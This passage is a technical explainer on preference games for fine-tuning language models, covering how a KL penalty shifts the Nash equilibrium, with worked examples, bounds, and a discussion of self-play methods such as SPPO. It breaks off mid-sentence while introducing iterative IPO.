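# Regularised and unregularised preference games: when a KL penalty moves the equilibrium away from the preferences it was meant to serve

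## What is a preference game, and what does a KL penalty add to it?

A preference game is a two-player game in which each player picks a language model, and a player's payoff is the share of comparisons that its model's responses win against the other player's. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed fine-tuning language models towards the equilibrium of such a game, a model that no rival beats in more than half of all comparisons. Most methods that followed add a KL penalty, which lowers a player's payoff as its model moves away from a fixed starting model. The penalty makes training more stable, but it also changes the payoffs, which generally changes the equilibrium.

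In this literature, a language model is a policy π, which is a probability distribution over the responses y that the model can give to a prompt x. The notation below omits x wherever a single prompt is enough to make the point.

### Comparisons, scores and cycles

Developers fine-tune language models on comparisons because annotators find it hard to put an absolute grade on a response and much easier to say which of two responses is better. The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns these comparisons into scores. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a single number r(y), and then train the policy to produce responses with high numbers. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

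P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)))

Here P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a person prefers y to y′, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any difference in scores to a number between 0 and 1. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If three responses have scores 0, log 2 and log 9, their odds are 1 to 2 to 9, so the third is preferred to the first with probability 9/10, the second to the first with probability 2/3, and the third to the second with probability 9/11.

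A model that gives each response y a single score r(y) predicts that a majority prefers y to y′ exactly when r(y) is larger than r(y′). Because scores are ordered, if the model predicts that most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, it must also predict that most prefer A to C, however much data it is trained on. Preferences with this property are called transitive.

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when every member has a consistent ranking. Suppose users ask a chatbot for the best way to spend a Sunday, an example from *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026), and the candidate answers are going outdoors, reading a book and watching television. Suppose also that the users are split equally among three rankings that Munos and colleagues use in their illustration. One third rank television first, then outdoors, then reading. Another third rank reading first, then television,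 then outdoors. The remaining third rank outdoors first, then reading, then television. Two thirds of the users then prefer outdoors to reading, two thirds prefer reading to television, and two thirds prefer television to outdoors. The table gives the share of users who prefer the answer in the row to the answer in the column.

| | outdoors | reading | television |
|---|---|---|---|
| outdoors | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
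| reading | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| television | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce this table. Munos and colleagues prove that it does reproduce each response's average win rate against the mix of responses in the training data. If the three answers are equally common in the data, each has an average of 1/2, so all three get the same score and the reward model predicts an even split for pairs on which people split two to one. If "outdoors" instead makes up half of the data and the other two answers a quarter each, the averages become 13/24 for television, 12/24 for outdoors and 11/24 for reading. Television then gets the highest score, although users' preferences have not changed.

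Psychologists have long argued over whether individuals have cyclic preferences, and Liu and colleagues cite a 1969 work by Tversky as evidence that they can. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, cite a 1954 study by May as evidence of cycles in populations' preferences. These studies show that cycles are possible, but they predate language models by decades and are little evidence of how common cycles are in preferences between chatbot answers. The Bradley-Terry model can also fail without any cycle. Liu and colleagues note that if two groups each follow their own Bradley-Terry model, a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general describe both groups together.

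### The game and its 50% guarantee

A preference model compares responses without scoring each one separately. It takes a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and returns P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The only condition is that P(y ≻ y′ | x) and P(y′ ≻ y | x) add up to 1, so the probability for any response against itself is 1/2. The table above meets this condition even though its preferences form a cycle. In practice, the preference model is usually another trained network that processes both responses together.

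The win rate P(π ≻ π′) of policy π over policy π′ is the probability that a response drawn from π beats one drawn from π′, averaged over prompts. In the preference game, player 1 picks π and receives P(π ≻ π′), while player 2 picks π′ and receives P(π′ ≻ π). The two payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players have the same options and the same payoff rule.

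A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that one exists, and because of the symmetry there is always one in which both players use the same policy, π★. The guarantee that makes this policy attractive takes two lines to prove:

P(π ≻ π★) ≤ P(π★ ≻ π★) = 1/2 for every π, because no player gains by switching from π★ to π.

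P(π★ ≻ π) = 1 − P(π ≻ π★) ≥ 1/2, because the two win rates add up to 1.

So π★ wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival. In the Sunday example, the equilibrium gives each of the three answers a third of the time and wins exactly half of its comparisons against any rival. A policy that always gave the same answer would lose two to one to one of the other answers. When preferences do follow a Bradley-Terry model and one response has the top score, the equilibrium always gives that response.

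Liu and colleagues restrict the game to policies that use only responses the initial model could already have produced, so the guarantee about "any rival" doesn't cover a rival with a better answer from outside that set.

There can also be more than one equilibrium. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, describe it as unique when they introduce the game, but two responses that people like equally well are enough for a counterexample. Every mixture of the two wins exactly half the time against every other mixture, so all of them are equilibria. (Their convergence theorem allows for a set of equilibria, so the slip does little harm there.)

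To say how far a policy is from equilibrium, researchers use the duality gap:

DualGap(π) = max P(π′ ≻ π) − min P(π ≻ π″)

The maximum runs over all rivals π′ and the minimum over all rivals π″. Since a rival's win is the policy's loss, the second term equals 1 minus the first, and the gap is twice the amount by which the best rival's win rate exceeds 1/2. For example, against a policy that answers "outdoors" half the time and each of the other two answers a quarter of the time, television wins 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 13/24 of comparisons, outdoors wins 12/24 and reading wins 11/24. A rival that mixes answers gets an average of these win rates, so it can't do better than always answering "television". The duality gap is therefore 2 × 13/24 − 1 = 1/12. A policy that always answers "outdoors" loses to television two times in three, so its gap is 1/3. The gap is zero exactly when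 the policy is an equilibrium, as the even mixture is.

### Charging for distance

The penalty needs a measure of how far one policy lies from another, and nearly all of this work uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π′) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π′(y)), summed over all responses y

Suppose a starting model gives each of two answers half the time, and a fine-tuned policy gives the first answer three quarters of the time. The KL divergence of the policy from the starting model is 0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5), or about 0.131 with natural logarithms. For a policy that always gives the first answer, it is log 2, or about 0.693. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it is infinite if the policy ever gives a response to which the starting model assigns probability zero. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the two distributions,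 so the divergence of the starting model from the policy in the first example is about 0.144.

The model from which the penalty measures is the reference policy, π_ref. Usually it is the model as it stood before preference training. The regularised game keeps the same two players and the same choices but pays player 1

P_τ(π₁ ≻ π₂) = P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − τKL(π₁‖π_ref) + τKL(π₂‖π_ref)

where τ, the penalty strength, is a positive number that the developer sets. The minus term is player 1's own charge. The plus term looks odd at first, since it credits player 1 with the other player's charge, but it has no effect on what player 1 should do, because player 1 has no control over π₂. Its job is bookkeeping: with it, the two payoffs still add up to 1. Each player in effect maximises win rate minus τ times its own divergence from the reference.

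The KL penalty is in units of win rate. With τ = 0.1, the penalty for the policy in the two-answer example is 0.013, a little over one percentage point. Munos and colleagues set τ to 0.008 in a summarisation experiment. The penalty can still be larger there than in the two-answer example, because the divergence between two language models adds up over all the tokens in a response. At a divergence of 10, it would be eight percentage points.

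Given an opponent π₂, the best reply in this game has a closed form. Player 1 should take each response's probability under the reference and multiply it by exp(P(y ≻ π₂)/τ), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. At equilibrium both players use the same policy and each is the best reply to the other, so the regularised equilibrium π_τ satisfies

π_τ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_τ)/τ)

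π_τ gives positive probability to every response that has positive probability under the reference, including responses that people never prefer. An equilibrium of the unregularised preference game can give these responses zero probability.

Munos and colleagues prove that the regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. Existence follows from a standard theorem, because the win rate is linear in each player's policy and the charge is convex. The uniqueness argument is worth seeing, since it shows what the penalty buys. In the case where both players use the same policy it comes down to a cancellation. Suppose π_a and π_b both satisfy the equation above. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives, for every response y,

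log π_a(y) − log π_b(y) = [P(y ≻ π_a) − P(y ≻ π_b)]/τ + a constant

Multiplying both sides by π_a(y) − π_b(y) and summing over all responses removes the constant, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The left side becomes KL(π_a‖π_b) + KL(π_b‖π_a). On the right, the win rates combine to 1/2 + 1/2 − P(π_a ≻ π_b) − P(π_b ≻ π_a), which is zero. KL divergences cannot be negative, so both are zero and π_a equals π_b. The full proof uses the same cancellation to cover pairs of different policies.

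The argument does not apply when τ is zero, so ties can leave the preference game with many equilibria. In the example of two equally liked responses, the regularised game keeps only one of these equilibria, the reference policy.

Zhou and colleagues define the duality gap for both games, replacing P with P_τ in the regularised one. The policy π_τ has a gap of zero in the regularised game but may have a positive gap in the preference game, so a claim that a method "converges to the Nash equilibrium" is ambiguous unless it specifies which game.

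### The economists' name for it

Several of these papers call π_τ a quantal response equilibrium. The term comes from McKelvey and Palfrey's *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995), which models how people actually play. Players in the model make errors but choose better options more often than worse ones, and they expect their opponents to do the same. With logit errors, the probability of an option rises exponentially with its expected payoff, as in the equation for π_τ but without multiplying by the reference policy.

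Because of that missing factor, papers differ in what they call a quantal response equilibrium. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, use the name for the solution of a game with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. This bonus is the same as a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy, one that gives every option equal probability. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, also keep the name for that case and describe KL penalties towards other policies as giving further "regularized solution concepts". Zhou and colleagues apply the name to any reference policy, as do Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*. A pretrained language model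 is far from uniform, so a theorem proved for a uniform reference does not automatically apply when the reference is a language model. Some theorems do extend to non-uniform references, including the convergence result of Sokota and colleagues.

The two parameters also serve different purposes. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted their model to data from laboratory games, where the parameter describes how error-prone the players are. In fine-tuning, a developer chooses τ, which doesn't describe anyone's errors.

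### "True human preferences"

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues object that methods which solve the regularised game end up "failing to accurately reflect true human preferences". They repeat this claim without qualification in their introduction and soften it only in the convergence theory, where they write that the shift in the equilibrium "potentially" has this effect.

"True" has a narrow meaning here. Wang and colleagues contrast the regularised game with the original game, whose payoff is the preference model P alone, so missing the true preferences means missing the equilibrium of the game without the penalty. Liu and colleagues make the same complaint without using the word "true", objecting that the regularised equilibrium no longer guarantees a 50% win rate against every rival. This follows from the definitions, because π_τ guarantees a payoff of at least 1/2 only after both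 players' KL penalties are included. A rival far from the reference policy can win more than half of the comparisons and still have a lower payoff than π_τ once its larger penalty is counted.

The KL penalty does not affect how accurately P represents people's preferences. The preference model that Munos and colleagues trained for summaries agreed with human raters on about 78% of test comparisons at its best, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. Some of the remaining disagreement may be noise in the ratings, but the model is still only an approximation of people's preferences.

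*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) uses "true" in this second sense. It distinguishes a true preference oracle from the imperfect one available to an algorithm, and proves a lower bound on the duality gap that can result. The proof uses two worlds with different true preferences, both compatible with the same imperfect oracle. An algorithm with access only to that oracle must return the same policy in both worlds, and in at least one of them its duality gap is at least a fixed multiple of the oracle's error. The bound applies to any such algorithm, including one that finds the exact unpenalised equilibrium of the game defined by the imperfect oracle.

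## Why do the two equilibria differ, and by how much?

The regularised equilibrium differs from a Nash equilibrium of the preference game because the reference policy's probabilities appear in the equation for it given earlier:

π_τ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_τ)/τ)

The exponential factor raises the share of responses with high win rates, but it multiplies their share under the reference, so a response that is rare under the reference stays rare unless its advantage in win rate is large relative to τ. The resulting loss depends on τ, the reference and the preferences.

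### Where the formula comes from

Fix an opponent π₂ and let π̂ be the policy proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π₂)/τ), with Z as the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives P(y ≻ π₂) = τ log Z + τ log(π̂(y)/π_ref(y)). Averaging this over the responses of any policy π, and then subtracting the KL penalty, leaves

P(π ≻ π₂) − τKL(π‖π_ref) = τ log Z − τKL(π‖π̂)

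Player 1 controls only the last term, and its best choice is π = π̂, which makes that term zero. When π_τ is both the opponent's policy and the best reply to it, this gives the equation above.

Zhou and colleagues write the same condition in logits, the unnormalised log-probabilities that a network outputs. The logit of each response at equilibrium is its logit under the reference plus its win rate divided by τ. If one response is ten times rarer than another under the reference, its win rate must be higher by τ log 10, or about 2.3τ, for the two to be equally common at equilibrium. That is 23 percentage points at τ = 0.1 and just under two points at τ = 0.008, the value in the summarisation experiment of Munos and colleagues. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the odds between two responses at equilibrium can differ from their odds under the reference by at most a factor of exp(1/τ), however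 strong people's preferences are. At τ = 1 that factor is 2.7.

The formula also shows that some bias remains at every positive τ unless the reference policy is already a Nash equilibrium. Suppose π_τ, which uses every response that the reference can give, is a Nash equilibrium among policies limited to those responses. Then none of them wins more than half of its comparisons against π_τ, and since their average is exactly half, each wins exactly half. The exponential factor is therefore the same for all of them, and π_τ equals π_ref. In the Sunday example, this happens if the reference gives each of the three answers a third of the time.

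### Two answers

Suppose people prefer answer a to answer b with probability 1/2 + δ. Against a policy that gives a with probability p, answer a wins 1/2 + (1 − p)δ of comparisons and b wins 1/2 − pδ. The difference is δ whatever p is, so the fixed point has a simple solution:

π_τ(a)/π_τ(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp(δ/τ)

Take δ = 0.1, so that a wins 60% of the time, and a reference that gives a only 10% of the time. The unregularised equilibrium always answers a. With τ = 0.1, the odds of a rise from 1/9 to e/9, or about 0.30, which means that π_τ gives the preferred answer only 23% of the time. It wins about 42% of its comparisons against a rival that always answers a. For a to become the likelier answer, exp(δ/τ) has to exceed 9, and that requires τ below about 0.046. (The figures in this example and the next are new calculations from the fixed-point equation, not published results.)

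The preferences here contain no cycle, and a Bradley-Terry model fits them perfectly. The penalty alone causes the bias, so developers who expect transitive preferences will still face it.

The loss against "always a" is (1 − p)δ. With τ still at 0.1 and the reference still at 10%, this loss is largest when the preference for a is clear but moderate, peaking at about 11 percentage points when a wins roughly 70% of the time. If everyone prefers a, so that δ = 0.5, the exponential factor is large enough to raise the probability of a to 94%, and the loss is three points. If people are nearly indifferent, π_τ hardly moves from the reference, but the loss is small because δ is small.

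### Three answers in a cycle

Liu and colleagues test training algorithms on a three-response game with a mixed equilibrium. Response b beats a with probability 0.9, c beats b with probability 0.9, and a beats c with probability 0.8. The only Nash equilibrium gives a, b and c probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Liu and colleagues start every algorithm from the policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), which serves as the reference here. The table gives the regularised equilibrium at three penalty strengths and its win rate against the best rival.

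| Policy | a | b | c | Worst-case win rate | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 36.0% | always c |
| π_τ, τ = 1 | 0.185 | 0.471 | 0.344 | 36.7% | always c |
| π_τ, τ = 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.445 | 47.1% | always c |
| π_τ, τ = 0.01 | 0.356 | 0.270 | 0.374 | 49.5% | always a |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.364 | 0.273 | 0.364 | 50.0% | none |

At τ = 1 the solution of the game is barely better than the untrained policy. At τ = 0.1 most of the loss has gone, but the policy is still visibly wrong. It gives c a probability of 0.445, which is higher than both the reference's 0.3 and the Nash equilibrium's 0.364, so π_τ does not lie on the line between the two.

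The overshoot follows from the formula. Response a is rare under the reference and b is common, so a needs a higher win rate than b to become about as common. Because a wins only against c, its win rate is high enough only if the policy produces c more often than the Nash equilibrium does. In a cycle, a low reference probability for one response can therefore distort the share of another.

Wang and colleagues use a plot to illustrate that stronger regularisation generally speeds up convergence but moves the solution further from the original equilibrium.

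### A bound on the lost win rate

The derivation of the best reply also yields a bound for any game. Put π_τ in the place of the opponent, so that π̂ is π_τ too, and consider any rival π′ whose responses the reference can also give:

P(π′ ≻ π_τ) − τKL(π′‖π_ref) = τ log Z − τKL(π′‖π_τ)

When the rival is π_τ itself, the win rate is 1/2 and the last term disappears, so τ log Z = 1/2 − τKL(π_τ‖π_ref). Substituting this gives the rival's exact win rate:

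P(π′ ≻ π_τ) = 1/2 + τ[KL(π′‖π_ref) − KL(π_τ‖π_ref) − KL(π′‖π_τ)]

The last divergence cannot be negative, so leaving it out can only overstate the rival's win rate. Since the two win rates add up to 1,

P(π_τ ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 − τ[KL(π′‖π_ref) − KL(π_τ‖π_ref)]

Liu and colleagues prove a slightly stronger inequality, which keeps the third divergence, as a step in their convergence proof.

The bound still guarantees that π_τ wins at least half of its comparisons with any rival that is no further from the reference than π_τ is, because the bracket is then zero or negative. Only rivals that are further away can beat π_τ, and their advantage is at most τ times the extra divergence.

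The exact equation is more informative than the bound when the rival always gives a single response y. It then becomes

P(y ≻ π_τ) = 1/2 + τ[log(π_τ(y)/π_ref(y)) − KL(π_τ‖π_ref)]

The strongest rival is thus the response whose probability has grown by the largest factor relative to the reference. In the cyclic game at τ = 0.1, this is c, whose probability grows by a factor of 1.48, compared with 1.37 for a. At τ = 0.01 it is a, with a factor of 1.78. Under the penalty, a response gains probability only if it keeps winning more than its competitors, so a large gain indicates an advantage that the policy has not fully used.

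One can also compare two regularised equilibria that share a reference but have different penalty strengths, τ₁ < τ₂. Writing the exact equation twice, with each policy once as the rival, and adding the results gives

P(π_τ₁ ≻ π_τ₂) = 1/2 + [τ₁τ₂/(τ₂ − τ₁)] · [KL(π_τ₁‖π_τ₂) + KL(π_τ₂‖π_τ₁)]

The second term is never negative, so the equilibrium with the weaker penalty wins at least half of the comparisons against the one with the stronger penalty. In the cyclic game, the policy for τ = 0.1 wins 51.8% against the policy for τ = 1. A weaker penalty also improves the win rate against the best rival in both examples, but this head-to-head result does not prove that it always does, because preferences can cycle.

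The bound can be well above the true loss. In the two-answer example, it allows a loss of 22 percentage points to the rival that always answers *a*, but the true loss is just under eight. The 14.6-point difference is the divergence that the bound leaves out. In the cyclic game, the true loss for small τ is about 0.48τ, while a bound that uses only the smallest reference probability, 0.2, gives τ log 5, or about 1.6τ.

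### Why a small τ can still matter for long responses

The bound can be large even when τ is small, because it multiplies τ by a KL divergence that can be very large for whole responses. This matters because language-model experiments often use a much smaller τ than the examples do. Liu and colleagues got the best results from two of their baseline methods when they set 1/η, the inverse of the step size, to 0.002. For the baseline that solves a regularised game, they also fixed ητ at 1/3, so τ was about 0.00067.

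A language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so if the reference model gives each token in a 300-token response a probability of about 37%, the whole response has a probability of about e^−300. A rival that always gives this response has a divergence of about 300 from the reference. Multiplying this by 0.00067 gives about 0.2, so the bound allows π_τ's win rate against the rival to be as low as 30%, which is 20 percentage points below 50%.

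A loss of nearly that size is possible. Suppose all of the reference's other responses are equally good, and this one beats each of them with probability 1/2 + δ. The two-answer formula then gives odds of about exp(−300 + δ/τ). If the response wins 69% of the time, the exponent is −15, so π_τ produces it about three times in ten million and loses the full 19 points. If it wins 71% of the time, the exponent is +15 and π_τ produces it almost every time. With responses this long, the penalty works like a threshold at τ · log(1/π_ref(y)). The policy almost never produces a response whose advantage is below the threshold, and almost always produces one whose advantage is above it.

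A rival that always gives one exact sequence of tokens is an extreme case, however. Good answers usually have many variants, and a rival can draw on all of them. Suppose one in a thousand of the reference's responses has some quality that people like. A rival that gives only those responses, in the reference's own proportions, has a divergence of log 1000, or 6.9, even if each of them has a probability near e^−300. At τ = 0.00067 it can beat π_τ by at most half a percentage point. A small τ is therefore close to harmless if the reference already gives better answers now and then. It may do harm if the reference would almost never write the better answer, such as a long proof that depends on an unusual idea.

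Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give some evidence on realistic distances in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*. They calculated an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two of Google's chat models, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it. They also cite an earlier study in which the average ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the initial model exceeded e^25 during RLHF. Multiplied by 0.00067, a divergence of 456.4 gives a ceiling of about 30 percentage points, and one of 25 gives less than two. With a τ of 0.033, the larger setting that Liu and colleagues needed for stable training on Llama-3, even a divergence of 25 gives a ceiling above 50 points, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 50 points.

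Ye and colleagues write that their approximate solution wins almost half of its comparisons against any rival when the penalty is weak enough for the KL term to be "roughly omitted". This is correct if τ times the divergence is small for every rival that matters, but a small τ alone does not ensure that.

All of these figures are upper bounds on the loss. Head-to-head tests give lower bounds, because a policy's worst-case loss is at least as large as its loss to any one rival. Ye and colleagues trained three models with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method that fits a policy to a fixed set of comparisons under a KL penalty, and varied only the KL coefficient. On about 3,000 held-out prompts, the model with a coefficient of 0.1 won 67% of comparisons against the model with 0.5 and 77% against the model with 1.0. The judge was the same preference model that had labelled the training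 data. By its standard, the model with the strongest penalty has a worst-case win rate of at most 23%.

The direction of the result agrees with the formula for two penalty strengths, but its size does not test the formula. IPO in this form optimises for the best reply to a fixed opponent, so these models are not regularised equilibria. The coefficients are also on a different scale, because Ye and colleagues averaged log-probabilities over the length of the response. They did this after finding that training without averaging normally failed to converge. With averaging, a coefficient of 0.1 is equivalent to a τ of about 0.0003 for two responses of 300 tokens each. The same coefficient may therefore represent quite different penalty strengths in different papers.

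### The limit as the penalty shrinks

If the number of responses is finite, a rival's divergence from the reference is at most log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive probability the reference gives to any response. The worst-case loss is then at most τ log(1/p_min), which goes to zero with τ, so every limit of π_τ as τ goes to zero is a Nash equilibrium among policies that use only the reference's responses. For a language model, p_min is so small that this bound is of little use for any particular τ.

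If the preference game has several equilibria, the limit is the one closest to the reference, in the sense of having the smallest KL(π★‖π_ref). To see why, put an equilibrium π★ in the place of the rival in the exact equation. It wins at least half of its comparisons against anything, including π_τ, so the bracket cannot be negative:

KL(π_τ‖π_ref) ≤ KL(π★‖π_ref) − KL(π★‖π_τ) ≤ KL(π★‖π_ref)

So no equilibrium is closer to the reference than π_τ is, and the same holds for its limit. Since the limit is itself an equilibrium, it has the smallest divergence of any equilibrium. No other equilibrium can have the same divergence, because a mixture of the two would also be an equilibrium and, by strict convexity, would have a smaller divergence.

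Suppose the outdoors answer in the Sunday example has two wordings, "go for a walk" and "take a walk", which people like equally well. Any policy that gives reading a third of the time, television a third of the time and the two wordings a third between them is an equilibrium, however it divides that third. The two wordings have the same win rate in the fixed-point equation, so their ratio under π_τ is the same as under the reference at every τ, and in the limit. If the reference gives "go for a walk" four times as often as "take a walk", so does the equilibrium that the penalty selects.

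A method without a penalty can reach the same equilibrium. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that their algorithm, which plays the preference game directly, converges to the equilibrium π★ with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy, provided some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. When the starting policy is the reference, π★ is also the limit of π_τ. From a uniform start, it is the equilibrium that spreads its probability most evenly.

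### One equilibrium or infinitely many?

Researchers disagree about how often this selection matters. Wang and colleagues claim that the equilibrium is unique and cite several papers in support, including one in which Ye and colleagues claim uniqueness only for the regularised game. Chen and colleagues write that general preference matrices "typically have infinitely many" equilibria. It follows from linear algebra that if win probabilities can take any value, almost every preference table has exactly one equilibrium, and the exceptions require an exact numerical coincidence.

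To prove this, we subtract 1/2 from every entry of the preference table. Each entry is then a margin of victory, and the margin of y′ over y is minus that of y over y′. Let S be the set of responses that at least one equilibrium uses. A mixture of equilibria is also an equilibrium, so some equilibrium π̂ uses all of S. No response wins more than half of its comparisons against any given equilibrium π, and π̂, which mixes all the responses in S, wins exactly half. Each response in S must therefore win exactly half against π.

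This gives one linear equation for each response in S, and every equilibrium solves all of them. Two different equilibria would be two independent solutions. A table of margins with an odd number of rows always has one solution, up to scale, and has further ones only if certain combinations of its entries cancel exactly. A table with an even number of rows has no solution other than zero unless there is such a cancellation. For two responses, with margin m₁₂, the condition is m₁₂ = 0, which is a tie. For four responses it is

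m₁₂m₃₄ − m₁₃m₂₄ + m₁₄m₂₃ = 0

If the margins vary continuously, such an equation holds with probability zero. So, except in these coincidental cases, the equilibrium is unique and mixes an odd number of responses.

No coincidence is possible when an odd number of annotators each choose a winner in every comparison. Multiplying the margins by twice the number of annotators turns each of them into an odd whole number. The expression that would have to be zero has one term for every way of dividing the responses into pairs, and the number of ways is always odd (three for four responses, 15 for six). A sum of an odd number of odd terms is odd, so it cannot be zero. S therefore cannot contain an even number of responses. If S contains an odd number, removing one response leaves a table with an even number of responses, whose terms cannot sum to zero, and this is enough to rule out a second solution.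 The same argument covers tournament games, in which only the majority's choice counts and no vote is tied.

Wang and colleagues' description therefore fits the typical case. Chen and colleagues' claim holds for tables with exact ties or duplicates, like the two wordings of the outdoors answer. Near-duplicates are common because language offers many ways to say the same thing, but a trained preference model will rarely give two different texts exactly the same win rates against everything else.

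When two answers are near-duplicates, a tiny change in preferences can completely change which one a unique equilibrium uses. If people prefer "go for a walk" to "take a walk" with probability 0.5001 and the two wordings do equally well against the other answers, the preference game has only one equilibrium, which never uses the second wording. If the preference reverses by the same tiny amount, the equilibrium drops the first wording instead. In the regularised game with τ = 0.008, the same difference changes the odds between the two wordings by only about 1%. The choice between them changes the win rate by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, so the penalty has almost no effect on win rate here, but it determines which of the two wordings people see.

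## How do alignment methods come to solve the regularised game?

Most alignment methods built on preference games solve the regularised version because training on the unregularised one may never converge. When preferences form a cycle, the policy can circle the equilibrium under the standard training rule, and only the average of the policies produced during training gets closer to it. Adding a KL penalty towards a fixed reference stops the circling, so the policy itself converges, but it converges to the regularised equilibrium π_τ rather than to an equilibrium of the unregularised game.

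Developers also use the penalty because preference models become unreliable far from the reference policy. The convergence problem would exist even with a perfect preference model.

### Why self-play goes in circles

A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to fill in the whole preference table and solve for the equilibrium directly. Training methods instead improve a policy in steps, and because both players have the same options, one model can play both sides. This is self-play. Its standard update rule is mirror descent, which in this form also goes by the name of multiplicative weights. At step k, it replaces the current policy π_k with the policy π that maximises

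P(π ≻ π_k) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_k)

The step size η sets how far one update may go. The solution looks like the best reply in the regularised game, with the current policy in place of the reference:

π_next(y) = π_k(y) · exp(ηP(y ≻ π_k)) / Z_k

Here Z_k is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the three-answer game of Liu and colleagues, b beats a, c beats b and a beats c, and the equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). Against the starting policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), a wins 39% of comparisons, b 46% and c 64%. An update with η = 0.3 moves the policy to (0.193, 0.494, 0.313). The share of a falls because a loses to b and b is still common, even though a's equilibrium share is nearly twice as large. Once c has largely replaced b, a becomes the best answer and its share rises, until a is so common that b does well again.

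One can prove that the circles never close in on the equilibrium. Suppose an equilibrium π★ gives every response positive probability, so that every response wins exactly half of its comparisons against it, and π★ wins exactly half against π_k. Taking logarithms of the update and averaging over π★ gives

KL(π★‖π_next) − KL(π★‖π_k) = log Z_k − η/2

Z_k is the average of exp(ηP(y ≻ π_k)) over the policy's own responses, whose average win rate against the policy is 1/2. An average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, so log Z_k is at least η/2. The two are equal only if all responses do equally well against π_k, in which case π_k is an equilibrium. If some responses do better than others, the update increases the divergence from π★.

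The increase is small when η is small, so the path looks like a slowly widening orbit. In the three-answer game with η = 0.3, a policy near the equilibrium takes about 100 updates to complete a lap and ends it about a fifth further out. (These figures come from a linear approximation of the update around the equilibrium.)

None of this happens if one response beats every other. The equilibrium then always gives that response, and mirror descent converges to it if the step size is small enough. The penalty is therefore needed for convergence only when preferences cycle among the best responses.

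### The average converges, but it is many models

Mirror descent does solve the preference game in a weaker sense. Let π̄ be the equal mixture of the first T policies. Adding up the logarithms of the updates, and using a standard inequality to bound each log Z_k by η/2 + η²/8, gives for any rival π′

P(π′ ≻ π̄) ≤ 1/2 + KL(π′‖π_1)/(ηT) + η/8

With the best η, the rival's advantage is at most √(KL(π′‖π_1)/(2T)), which goes to zero as T grows. This is average-iterate convergence, as opposed to last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

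The guarantee requires many policies. The earlier rival, which gives only the best one in a thousand of the starting model's responses, has a divergence of 6.9. The bound requires a mixture of about 34,500 policies to keep this rival's advantage below one percentage point. Fewer may be enough in practice, but even a few dozen large models are expensive to keep.

In an earlier version of their paper, Liu and colleagues write that averaging the outputs of several language models means serving all of them at once, and that to their knowledge nobody has done this. Picking one stored policy at random for each response also samples from the mixture and takes less computation, but the developer still has to keep every policy stored and ready to use. Averaging the networks' weights would leave only one model, but its policy would generally differ from the average policy, because a network's output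 probabilities are not linear in its weights.

Fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, has the same drawback. Each player repeatedly plays the best reply to the mixture of the opponent's past policies, and Munos and colleagues explain that the mixture is again what converges.

### SPO, SPPO and iterative IPO

Several alignment methods carry out mirror descent, or something close to it, on the unregularised game. They differ mainly in how they get a neural network to perform the update, since Z_k is a sum over all possible texts and can't be computed directly.

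Swamy and colleagues proposed Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) in 2024. According to Wang and colleagues, SPO relies on standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which approximate mirror descent, and uses the preference model to compute the payoff. Wang and colleagues also tested algorithms of this type on Kuhn poker and found poor last-iterate convergence even in that simplified game.

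A method with nearly the same name, SPPO, turns the update into a regression. Wu and colleagues, who also published in 2024, estimate each sampled response's win rate against the current policy and then train the network to minimise

[log(π(y)/π_k(y)) − η(P(y ≻ π_k) − 1/2)]²

This is the logarithm of the mirror descent update with log Z_k replaced by η/2. By the inequalities above, the replacement is exact at an equilibrium that uses every response and off by at most η²/8 elsewhere, or about 0.011 for η = 0.3. With small steps, SPPO should therefore circle as mirror descent does.

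Iterative IPO avoids estimating win rates. It samples pairs of responses from the current policy, asks the preference model for a winner y⁺ and a loser y⁻, and minimises

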